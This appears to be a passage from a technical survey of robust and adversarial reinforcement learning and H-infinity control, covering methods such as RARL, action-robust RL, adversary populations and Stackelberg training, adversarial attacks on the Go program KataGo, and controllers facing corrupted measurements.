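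#### Total cost became discounted expected reward

Discounting makes an infinite sum finite, which is convenient for learning. But it also makes slow failures look cheap. With the discount that Morimoto and Doya used, the Riccati equation for the one-state plant becomes

2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = p/τ,

and the controller still plays u = −px. At γ = 2, the undiscounted gain is 3.10. With τ = 1 it falls to exactly 2, and a controller with that gain has a worst-case gain of 2.24, above the level of 2 that the game was meant to secure. A discount factor of λ = 0.99 with 100 decisions per time unit corresponds to about this value of τ. With τ = 0.4, the controller's gain is 0.87, too small to stabilize the plant. The state grows forever even without a disturbance, and the discounted cost stays finite all the same.

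A longer τ reduces the problem but makes learning slower and noisier. In the undiscounted game, a finite cost under the worst disturbance already implied that the state returned to rest.

RARL's reward is also an expectation over random starting states and the randomness in the policies. If a fall reduces an episode's reward to zero, an agent that falls once in 100 episodes loses only 1% of its expected reward.

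#### A solved equation became gradient updates

The Riccati solution P also serves as a proof of the H-infinity bound, but RARL returns two networks with no such proof. Each phase improves one player against the current version of the other, and the procedure does not guarantee that the pair approaches a saddle point.

Pinto and colleagues deliberately chose not to solve for the equilibrium at every iteration. Methods that do so take time that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, which rules them out for a robot with several motors. Without that step, the same algorithm could train a walker with 17 state variables and contacts that nobody could linearize usefully.

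### An adversary inside the motors

RARL's designer has to decide where the adversary pushes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided this by letting the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions. Its strength is then a single number α between 0 and 1, and they defined two versions of the game:

- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. This resembles a sudden shove.
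- In the noisy version, the robot carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. This resembles a constant force, or a robot that is heavier than expected.

The versions look alike but differ mathematically. Take a one-step game with α = ½, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. In the noisy version, the robot executes (a + ā)/2. If the adversary knows the agent's action a, it plays ā = −a and the reward is 0. The agent does better by choosing 1 or −1 with equal probability, which guarantees an expected reward of at least ¼. In the probabilistic version, the expected reward is (a² + ā²)/2. The two actions appear in separate terms, so the agent plays 1, the adversary plays 0, and the expected reward is ½ regardless of who commits first.

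Tessler and colleagues proved that this holds generally. The probabilistic game always has a saddle point in which neither player randomizes, while the noisy game may require a randomizing agent. They also gave an algorithm for the probabilistic game that always converges if its calculations are exact. Each round finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error in the value by at most 1 − η(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds at η = 1 and 693 at η = 0.1. They expected the slower version to be less sensitive to errors.

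With neural networks the calculations are not exact, and Tessler and colleagues call their deep version a heuristic. It trains the agent for several gradient steps and then the adversary for one. They tuned it on Hopper and used the same settings for the other simulated robots, with α = 0.1. On most tasks, both versions outperformed an agent trained without an adversary when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of the chosen ones. Both versions usually performed better without any perturbation too.

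Part of that improvement may come from better exploration rather than robustness. Learning agents normally add noise to their actions to discover better ones, but the probabilistic agent beat the baseline even without such noise because the adversary's interference already supplied enough variety. When Tessler and colleagues removed the adversary from data collection but kept it in the learning rule, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of its advantage.

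In theory, the order of moves in the probabilistic game should not matter, so giving the adversary more updates than the agent should lead to the same result. In the experiments, the agent did worse, perhaps because it received fewer updates in the same training time.

The probabilistic version also did worse than the baseline at balancing a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for this task, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit it. The one-state plant shows why the adversary does the most harm in unstable systems. Let x' = x + a, where the executed action a is the blend from the noisy version and both players' actions lie between −1 and 1. When both players push as hard as they can in opposite directions, the agent can counter a state of size up to 1 − 2α, so even α = 0.1 removes a fifth of the region in which the agent can recover.

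An adversary that acts only through a robot's motors cannot reproduce everything that might happen to the robot. For example, it cannot push the torso sideways if no motor can. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover every worst case.

### Putting the price back

Some recent methods return to the game that penalizes the size of the disturbance. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* trains a simulated quadrotor to follow a moving target while an adversary applies forces in three directions and incurs a penalty of γ² per unit of squared force. During training, γ rises when the estimated objective J is positive, which weakens the adversary, and falls when J is negative. This replaces the linear theory's bisection search, but it uses a running estimate instead of a definite test.

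The test flights took place in random winds, with 500 flights per setting. The table compares the method with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm trained without an adversary, on the first of three flight paths. Lower costs are better.

| Maximum wind (m/s) | Cost, priced adversary | Cost, DDPG | Position error, priced adversary (m) | Position error, DDPG (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
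| 5 | −9.20 | −7.63 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 15 | −8.49 | −5.95 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 | −5.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

DDPG followed the target more closely in light winds, but it tilted and oscillated more, which left it vulnerable in strong winds. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because DDPG and the other standard algorithms trained only with random winds of up to 5 m/s, after failing to learn reasonable policies in stronger ones. That failure is a reason to use an adversary that adjusts its strength to the learner.

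Restoring the penalty on the disturbance does not restore the H-infinity bound, because J ≤ 0 no longer limits the disturbance's effect. The quadrotor's cost includes a negative constant at every step, as a reward for staying in the air, so the total can be negative however strongly the wind affects the flight. A total of −9.20 satisfies J ≤ 0 even at γ = 0. The study also reports a ratio of cost to squared wind as an H-infinity norm, but it averages over random winds instead of taking the worst case. The ratio depends heavily on the winds tested. On the first path, it is 247 in the lightest winds and 59 in winds of up to 15 m/s.

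### Adversaries with other goals

Other researchers keep the force limit and change the adversary's objective. Wu and colleagues observed that a RARL adversary often knocks a simulated walker down so early that the walker spends its training on or near the ground and learns little about walking. Their method, RACER, adds a risk penalty to the adversary's objective. For the walker, the penalty grows when the torso drops too low, leans too far or moves too fast. The adversary therefore attacks a steady walker and eases off when the walker is about to fall.

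RACER also changes how the players estimate values. Its underlying learning algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating values. When the adversary attacks, the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one falls far below the true value. RACER therefore penalizes the squared difference between them.

Wu and colleagues tested the result by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it. On a running task for the walker, RACER's agents scored 300 on average and RARL's 258, with standard deviations of about 50 across five training runs. On a one-legged balancing task, RACER averaged 190 and RARL 153, but RACER's standard deviation was 191, so five runs are too few to tell which method is better there.

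An adversary that eases off when a robot stumbles is almost the reverse of the adversary in H-infinity control, which pushes in proportion to the state and so pushes hardest when the system is furthest from rest. Easing off may train the agent better, but the adversary no longer represents the worst case, and the agent gets less practice in the states where a real gust would do the most damage.

*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, abandons the zero-sum game for the opposite reason. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the robot's reward may stop improving, and the robot then adapts to weak attacks. The method therefore also rewards the adversary for causing safety failures.

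## Does training against a learned opponent keep the guarantee?

Training against a learned opponent can keep the H-infinity guarantee when the plant is linear, but only if the starting controller already has the guarantee and the two players update in a suitable order. Otherwise, the training can destabilize the plant. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments, in which new opponents have repeatedly beaten agents that withstood earlier ones.

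### A game with a known answer

In their 2020 study of RARL, Zhang and colleagues ran the method on a linear-quadratic game, where the Riccati equation gives the right answer. Their main example is the plant

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t),

with a cost of x² + u² − 2.0736w² per step. Since 2.0736 is 1.44², the attenuation level is γ = 1.44.

If the controller plays u = kx and the adversary plays w = −lx, each step multiplies the state by 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15l. The saddle point is at k = 5.50 and l = 0.88.

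Without a disturbance, the loop is stable for every k between 3.78 and 8.22. Its worst-case gain is

0.15√(1 + k²)/(1 − |2.7 − 0.45k|),

which is below 1.44 only for k between about 4.95 and 6.66. Only the controllers in this narrower range are robustly stabilizing.

#### Starting from a controller that is only stable

Without disturbances, k = 4.6 shrinks the state to 63% of its size at each step, so it looks like a reasonable place to start, but its worst-case gain is 1.91.

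Suppose the adversary trains first, against this fixed controller and starting from l = 0. If the state starts at 1, the total cost is

J = (1 + k² − 2.0736l²)/(1 − (0.63 + 0.15l)²).

J is 37 at l = 0, 103 at l = 2 and 513 at l = 2.4. It goes to infinity as l approaches 2.47, where the adversary's push offsets the decay and the state stays at 1 forever. The output then adds 22.2 to J at every step, while the penalty subtracts 12.6. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and training it drives the system towards instability. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and the adversary's gain still rose out of the stable region.

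#### Starting from a robustly stabilizing controller

At k = 6.6 the worst-case gain is 1.37, so a best reply exists. It is l = −2.56, and it raises J only to 54. (The sign is negative because this controller overshoots zero, and the adversary pushes the state further past it.)

The problem arises in the next phase, when the adversary stays fixed at l = −2.56 and the controller learns. The adversary's penalty is now 13.6 per unit of squared state, which the controller's objective J subtracts. If k is below 3.55, this penalty exceeds the controller's own cost of 1 + k², so a larger state lowers J. J falls to 4.6 at k = 4 and −54 at k = 3, and it goes to minus infinity as k approaches 2.92.

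Without the adversary, a controller with k = 2.92 cannot stabilize the plant, and the state would grow by 38% per step. At this lower gain the controller no longer overshoots, so the adversary's fixed push, which used to do harm, now counteracts the state's growth, and the controller has learned to depend on it.

### The double-loop remedy

Zhang and colleagues address this problem with the training order already described for learning from samples, in which the adversary learns its reply to each controller before the controller is updated. This inner loop starts from l = 0 each time. The outer loop then updates the controller with a single natural policy gradient step, so the controller never trains long enough against an outdated opponent to exploit it.

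They proved that if the first controller is robustly stabilizing and the step size is below a computable limit, so is every later controller. The controllers converge to the saddle point, and the error after N outer steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The implicit regularization described earlier keeps each step safe. In the example, the largest permitted step size is about 0.018. With that step size, the gain moves from k = 6.6 to 5.78, 5.66 and 5.59 as it converges to 5.50.

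A robustly stabilizing controller already achieves the level γ, so the theorem assumes the guarantee at the start and shows that training preserves it. To find such a controller, Zhang and colleagues measure the worst-case gain at a slightly larger and a slightly smaller k, move k in the direction that lowers the gain, and repeat until it is below 1.44. Starting from k = 4.6, this succeeded, and even simple training with one update per player then converged. The procedure requires measuring the worst-case gain from a model or from data.

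Update schedules that need less computation had mixed results. Updating both players at once with the same step size worked well from robustly stabilizing initial policies. But some schedules that gave the adversary several updates per round failed even from such policies, and Zhang and colleagues do not know exactly what conditions these methods need to work.

A conference referee of the work by Zhang and colleagues asked why a designer who knows the plant's matrices would not simply use classical robust control. For this plant, there is little reason not to. The example is useful because it isolates a fault in the training procedure. Alternating updates fail even though the policy has one parameter, the gradients are exact, and a saddle point exists.

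### When there is nothing to converge to

With neural networks, the game may have no saddle point for training to reach. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the reward is neither convex nor concave in a network's parameters, so "max min" and "min max" generally differ.

Training may never converge, even in a game that has a saddle point. Suppose the controller chooses u to minimize the cost uw and the adversary chooses w to maximize it, with both between −1 and 1. The saddle point is u = w = 0. If each player in turn trains fully against the other's last move, w = 1 leads to u = −1, then w = −1, then u = 1, and then w = 1 again. If they take turns making small gradient steps, they circle the saddle point without getting closer, and if they step simultaneously, they spiral away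 from it. Adding a small penalty on w² to the adversary's objective makes the players who take turns spiral inwards, so the penalty that RARL dropped would also have helped its training converge.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate a related problem with the example of a robot that walks east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or reverses.

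For example, in the earlier game with cost (u + w)², an agent trained against an adversary that always plays w = 1 learns u = −1, which gives a cost of 0. If the adversary switches to w = −1, the agent's cost rises to 4. The safe choice, u = 0, keeps the cost at or below 1, but the agent has a reason to learn it only if it encounters both w = 1 and w = −1 in training.

Most learned policies add random noise to their actions, but the noise is drawn independently at each step, so pushes in opposite directions roughly cancel over an episode. A single adversary of this kind therefore cannot represent a strong, steady wind whose direction is unknown in advance.

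### A learned adversary gives only a lower bound

Suppose training does settle down, and the agent does well against its adversary. Let J(π, w) be the cost of policy π against adversary w, and let ŵ be the adversary that training found. Then

J(π, ŵ) ≤ the largest J(π, w) over all permitted w.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case cost. The Riccati equation provides one for linear plants, but training provides only the cost against the learned adversary. For example, if the adversary stopped learning at l = 2 against k = 4.6, the measured cost would be 103, even though the controller's worst-case cost is infinite.

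A good score against the adversary can mean that the agent is robust or that the adversary is weak. Because of this ambiguity, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings by comparing agents on separate tasks with altered mass and friction, rather than by their scores against adversaries.

They also swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Agents scored well against the adversary they had trained with but very badly against those from other runs. These other adversaries obeyed the same limits, so the agents' worst-case performance was much worse than their original scores suggested.

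Training a new adversary against the frozen agent is a stricter test, because the new adversary can specialize in that agent's weaknesses. It still gives only a lower bound on the damage a worst-case adversary could do. A win by the new adversary proves that the agent has a weakness, but a better adversary might still win where this one loses.

### Remedies for neural networks

#### More than one adversary

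Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), trains the agent against several adversaries, each starting from different random parameters. At the start of every episode, the algorithm picks one adversary at random, and the other adversaries don't learn from that episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit this by attacking differently.

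In the experiments, the adversaries added up to 0.25 to each component of the agent's action, which ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows rewards on eight held-out tests, averaged over ten training runs. In these tests, friction was high on some parts of the robot's body and low on others. The last column is for agents trained with domain randomization, which uses random mass and friction instead of an adversary.

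| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, but the gain was large only on Hopper. On Ant, the gain was 2%, and training against five adversaries worked no better than training against one. Agents trained against three adversaries also still performed well in the swap test.

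Domain randomization performed best on two of the three robots, helped by the designer's having specified which properties would vary. On Half-Cheetah, however, it did worse than no protection. Its agents had specialized in the low-friction cases and given up performance in the others, because the training objective rewards only the average.

Adding adversaries eventually stops helping. On Hopper, test performance peaked with about three adversaries, then roughly declined as the number rose to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary got too little training, since the total amount stayed the same.

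They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. Choosing an adversary at random may approximate an equilibrium in which the adversary randomizes, as the wind example requires, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong opponent. They suggest that giving a single adversary a source of randomness might distinguish the two explanations.

#### Letting the agent anticipate the reply

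Huang and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. This matches how people use a trained agent, since they fix its policy before it faces real conditions. The leader should therefore account for how the follower's response will change with the leader's policy.

Consider the cost uw − ½w². The adversary's best reply to u is w = u. Ordinary gradient descent changes u in proportion to the adversary's current move, w, which may be out of date. The Stackelberg update adds a correction for the way the reply depends on u:

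w + 1 × (u − w) = u.

The 1 is the rate at which the best reply changes with u, and u − w is the rate at which the cost changes with w. The current w cancels out, so the controller moves straight towards zero.

For a network with n parameters, this correction uses a matrix of n² second derivatives. The matrix for a policy with 5,000 parameters has 25 million entries, so the method takes a lot of computation without approximations.

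Huang and colleagues also changed the adversary's goal. A zero-sum adversary may create a situation that no agent could handle, and the agent then learns nothing. Their adversary maximizes

α × (the agent's loss) + (1 − α) × (the best reward achievable in that situation).

A separately trained second agent estimates the best achievable reward. At α = 1 the game is zero-sum. At α = 0.5 the adversary looks for situations in which the agent does much worse than it could have.

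In a simulated motorway merge, the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane before the agent's car could enter it, and after about 20 iterations the agent's reward had fallen to its minimum. The agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane, away from the other car. It also coped much better with levels of aggression it had not encountered in training.

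In the merging task, the zero-sum adversary was updated three times for each update of the agent. This is a mild version of the separation in the double-loop method, where the adversary learns much faster than the controller. The extra updates did not help here because they only led the adversary to the impossible situation sooner.

A second task, landing a simulated spacecraft whose engines respond late, tested the learning rule separately. In five training runs per method with α fixed at 0.5, the Stackelberg update trained more steadily and gave less variable results than alternating updates at ratios of 1:1 or 1:3. Values of α around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, and agents trained at 0.6 or above became too cautious.

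This success means giving up the original guarantee. An adversary that avoids impossible situations no longer searches for the worst case, so even solving its game perfectly would not bound the agent's loss.

#### Adding noise to the updates

Langevin methods add random noise to each gradient step, so the parameters keep changing and training samples a range of policies for each player instead of settling on one. The noise can move the players out of a poor local solution, and the range of policies can stand in for a randomized strategy.

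Wu and colleagues trained new adversaries against frozen agents, including agents trained with one such method, MixedNE-LD. MixedNE-LD scored below RARL on all four tasks. On three of them the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, MixedNE-LD averaged 238 and RARL 498. The results do not show how much either method improved on ordinary training, because Wu and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the agents that had trained without one.

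### Evidence from Go

With robots, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the training method or from a weak agent. This is much less of a problem in Go, where programs trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, far surpass humans. Go is also zero-sum and has exact rules and a limited set of legal moves, all of which should favour the defender.

KataGo is the strongest open-source program of this kind. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat it in an official game, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

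*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see its weights. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes the training as a curriculum in which the adversary faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

The adversary learned to make KataGo build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. By exploiting this one weakness, it won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs. Self-play had not exposed the weakness, probably because a copy of KataGo does not try to set up such rings.

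#### Three defences, all beaten

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training games. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.
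- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Search" is how many visits the program makes to possible future positions before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

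| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
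| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The nine-round defence is the closest to RARL. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so a designer who tested it only against those would have judged it nearly safe. The separately trained adversary beat it with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. More search cut that adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, but the last round's adversary still won 42% of games at the highest search level.

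KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, including the separately trained adversary's attack and the one on the vision transformer. Humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, so nine rounds of examples did not prepare them for the tenth.

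The vision transformer also lost, so it is less likely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar ones.

#### Other games

Training against learned opponents also leaves weaknesses in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) froze agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter and trained new opponents to exploit them. Agents trained in two-player games were usually harder to exploit than one trained in single-player games, but it was still difficult to produce agents that resisted exploitation.

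*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents trained by self-play in small games, mostly versions of poker, and let an adversary remove some of their actions. In one family of poker games, a learned adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. This suggests that random removal becomes a worse substitute for a learned adversary as games get larger. Further training did not restore the agents' performance.

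#### Is a large enough collection of attacks sufficient?

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they take this as a sign that training on enough different attacks might make the program fully robust. The bottleneck is finding those attacks. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

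Proposals include faster ways to generate varied attacks and methods that learn against a growing population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Another option is to keep updating the program while opponents are trying to exploit it, so that the attacker would no longer be able to practise against a frozen copy.

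## What if the adversary corrupts what the controller sees?

If the adversary can also corrupt the measurements, the controller has to estimate the state, and the best attenuation level it can reach usually gets worse. For linear plants, a second Riccati equation and one inequality determine how much worse. Reinforcement learning researchers have defined a similar game for neural-network policies, but most of their methods react to each observation separately and do not estimate the state.

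### One adversary, two places to act

Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *The Continuous-Time Problem with Imperfect-State Measurements*, give the controller a measured output y and let the same disturbance vector enter the plant and the measurement:

x' = Ax + Bu + Dw, y = Cx + Ew.

For the one-state plant, it is clearer to give the sensor error its own letter:

x' = x + u + w, y = x + v.

The controller may use only present and past values of y. It achieves the level γ if, starting from rest,

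∫(x² + u²) dt ≤ γ²∫(w² + v²) dt.

The objective penalizes the adversary equally for both kinds of disturbance, and the adversary can divide its energy between them as it likes. In games with a fixed starting time, Pan and Başar also treat the unknown starting state as part of the disturbance and penalize the adversary for it.

### Pushing while the sensor reads zero

The adversary does the most harm when it sets v = −x, so that the sensor reads zero, while using w to push the state away from rest. The controller cannot respond, because any controller that achieves a finite level must apply zero control when all its measurements have been zero. Otherwise it would incur a cost even when nothing disturbed the plant.

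During this hidden phase the state follows x' = x + w, and the objective J changes at the rate x² − γ²(w² + x²). Suppose the adversary makes the state grow at the rate μ, which takes w = (μ − 1)x. Bringing the state from near rest to a value ξ then lowers J by

[γ²(μ − 1)² + γ² − 1]ξ²/(2μ).

The best choice is μ = √(2 − 1/γ²), which reduces this loss to γ²(√(2 − 1/γ²) − 1)ξ².

Once the state reaches ξ, the adversary doesn't need to corrupt the sensor, because even a controller that sees everything from then on cannot keep the rest of J below pξ², where p solves the full-state Riccati equation.

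At γ = 2, the hidden phase lowers the adversary's objective by 1.29ξ² and the second phase raises it by 3.10ξ². The adversary can make this net gain arbitrarily large by increasing ξ, so no controller achieves this level. At γ = 3, the adversary would lose 3.37ξ² in the hidden phase and gain only 2.67ξ² in the second. The loss and gain are equal at γ = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73. With perfect measurements, the optimal level for this plant was 1. Pan and Başar use a similar two-phase argument to prove the corresponding limit for larger plants.

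### The second Riccati equation

In a general linear plant, the price of a hidden push to the state ξ is γ²ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ, where the matrix Σ solves

AΣ + ΣAᵀ − ΣCᵀCΣ + γ⁻²ΣQΣ + DDᵀ = 0.

This form assumes that separate components of w disturb the plant and the sensors, and that the sensor errors have unit weight. When Σ is large, the adversary can use little disturbance energy to move the state far without the measurements revealing it. Good sensors make Σ smaller through the term −ΣCᵀCΣ.

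Doyle and colleagues proved that a controller can bring the H-infinity norm below γ exactly when three conditions hold:

- The control equation has a suitable nonnegative solution P.
- The estimation equation has a suitable nonnegative solution Σ.
- The spectral radius of ΣP, meaning the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below γ².

When P and Σ are positive definite, the third condition is equivalent to ξᵀPξ < γ²ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ for every nonzero ξ. This means the adversary's penalty for a hidden push is always larger than what it can gain afterwards.

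For the one-state plant, A, B, C, D and Q are all equal to 1, so the two equations coincide:

2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.

So Σ = p, and the third condition becomes p² < γ², or p < γ. Setting p = γ in the equation gives γ² − 2γ − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is again 1 + √3.

Each equation has a positive solution for every γ above 1, so a designer who checked only the equations would be far too optimistic. Doyle and colleagues expect the third condition to fail first in most plants as γ falls. P usually grows without bound as γ approaches the level where its equation fails, so ΣP exceeds γ² before γ reaches that level.

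### Acting on the worst state

Once the two Riccati equations are solved, the controller still needs a rule for turning its measurements into a control input. Under Başar and Bernhard's certainty-equivalence principle, it applies the full-state feedback as if the state were the worst one consistent with those measurements.

To find that state, the controller computes a total for each possible current state ξ. The total is the largest J so far, over all disturbances that would have produced the recorded measurements and ended at ξ, plus the future cost from ξ, which is ξᵀPξ. The worst state x̂ is the ξ with the largest total, and the controller plays u = −BᵀPx̂.

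For the one-state plant, the largest J so far is a constant minus (γ²/p)(ξ − m)², where m is the state that maximizes the past part alone. Adding pξ² moves the maximum outwards to

x̂ = m/(1 − p²/γ²).

The worst state is therefore further from zero than m, because controlling a state far from rest adds more to the total. If p exceeded γ, the total would have no maximum, which also explains the third condition.

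Bernhard gives an equation that updates the worst state directly as measurements arrive. For this plant it reads

x̂' = (1 − p + p/γ²)x̂ + [p/(1 − p²/γ²)](y − x̂).

The first term is the motion the model predicts when both players use their best strategies, and the second corrects this prediction towards the measurement. The table shows the effect of γ. The last column is the largest gain from the disturbances w and v together to the output.

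| Level γ | Feedback gain p | Worst state when m = 1 | Control when m = 1 | Actual worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQG) | 2.41 | 1 | −2.41 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 1.69 | −4.30 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4.83 | −12.9 | 2.99 |
| 2.75 | 2.73 | 60.8 | −166 | 2.75 |

When γ is infinite, m is the Kalman filter's estimate, the most likely state under Gaussian noise, and the controller acts on it directly. This is LQG control, and its worst-case gain is about twice the optimum. The feedback gain p hardly changes down the table, so almost all the extra caution comes from the estimate.

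As γ approaches 2.73, the correction towards the measurement becomes so strong that the worst state follows y. In the limit, the controller is u = −2.73y, which has no memory and achieves the optimal level exactly. A controller therefore does not always need memory to achieve the best worst case. But with white noise in the sensor, this controller's input would have infinite average power. Many plants also need a controller with memory. If a sensor measures only the angle of a frictionless inverted pendulum, feedback proportional to the angle cannot make it settle, because damping requires an estimate of the speed.

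The estimation equation contains Q, the weights on the state in the cost, so changing these weights changes how the controller interprets the same measurements. The Kalman filter does not depend on the cost weights. For this reason, some control theorists considered estimation and control less completely separated in the H-infinity case. *A Separation Theorem for Expected Value and Feared Value Discrete Time Control* (Bernhard, 1996) offers another view, in which the weights play the role that the noise distribution plays in the Kalman filter.

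### When one worst state is not enough

Certainty equivalence can fail in nonlinear problems. Suppose the only possible states are x = 1 and x = −1, the data fit both equally well, and the cost is (x + u)². This is the earlier game of who moves first, with the unknown state as the opponent's move. The two states are equally bad, and acting as if either were the true state risks a cost of 4. The safe choice is again u = 0, although it is not the best response to either state.

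Bernhard proves that the principle works if swapping the minimum over u and the maximum over x changes the result only by a constant that does not depend on the data. The linear-quadratic game satisfies this condition when its three tests pass. Other games in which the cost curves upwards in u and downwards in x can satisfy it too. Bernhard sees little hope of satisfying the corresponding condition for average costs outside the linear-quadratic case, so the worst-case version may be more widely useful.

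When the condition fails, the controller has to keep the largest past J for every possible state, instead of a single estimate. This function, called the information state, resembles the probability distribution a Bayesian would maintain, with maxima in place of sums. The memory needed to store it grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a value function on a grid. *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games* extends certainty equivalence to some problems with more than one worst-case path of the state.

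### The state-adversarial MDP

In reinforcement learning, attacks on observations first drew attention because small changes to an image could fool a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned the problem into a game, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied RARL on linear plants.) At each step:

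1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually the states within a small distance ε of s.
3. The agent sees only ŝ and chooses an action with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state depend on the action and on the true state s.

#### The best attack on a fixed policy

If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its action is the choice of ŝ, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the agent is simply part of the environment. The adversary's problem therefore has an optimal solution. In a small problem, repeated updates of the value,

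V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [reward + λV(next state)],

converge to the agent's exact worst-case reward. In a large one, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a network to attack.

#### No best memoryless policy

Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. For example, a one-step game has two states, L and R. The action "left" earns 1 in L, "right" earns 1 in R, and any other choice earns nothing. The adversary may show the agent either state, whatever the true state is. Let a be the probability that the agent plays "left" when it sees L, and b the probability that it plays "left" when it sees R.

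In state L, the adversary shows whichever observation makes "left" less likely, so the agent's expected reward is min(a, b). In state R, the expected reward is 1 − max(a, b).

| Policy | Reward in L | Reward in R |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation (a = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ |

The policy that is perfect without an adversary performs worst of the four when there is one. No policy is best in both states, because the two rewards never add up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues use their own example to prove that randomizing can beat every deterministic policy and that an optimal memoryless policy need not exist.

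An agent with memory can do better. Suppose the state stays the same for ten steps and the agent can see its rewards. It can play "left" once and switch if it earns nothing, which earns at least 9 out of 10 in either state, whatever the adversary shows. A memoryless policy still has to divide a total reward of 10 between the two states.

#### Making the policy smooth

Zhang and colleagues did not try to solve the game directly. They proved that the reward an adversary can take away is at most

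α × the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ),

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A policy that acts almost the same way in neighbouring states therefore cannot lose much. The constant is α = 2[1 + λ/(1 − λ)²] times the largest reward. With λ = 0.99, it is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no attack can change the discounted total by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distributions differ by less than about 1%. It suggests a training method more than it certifies a trained policy.

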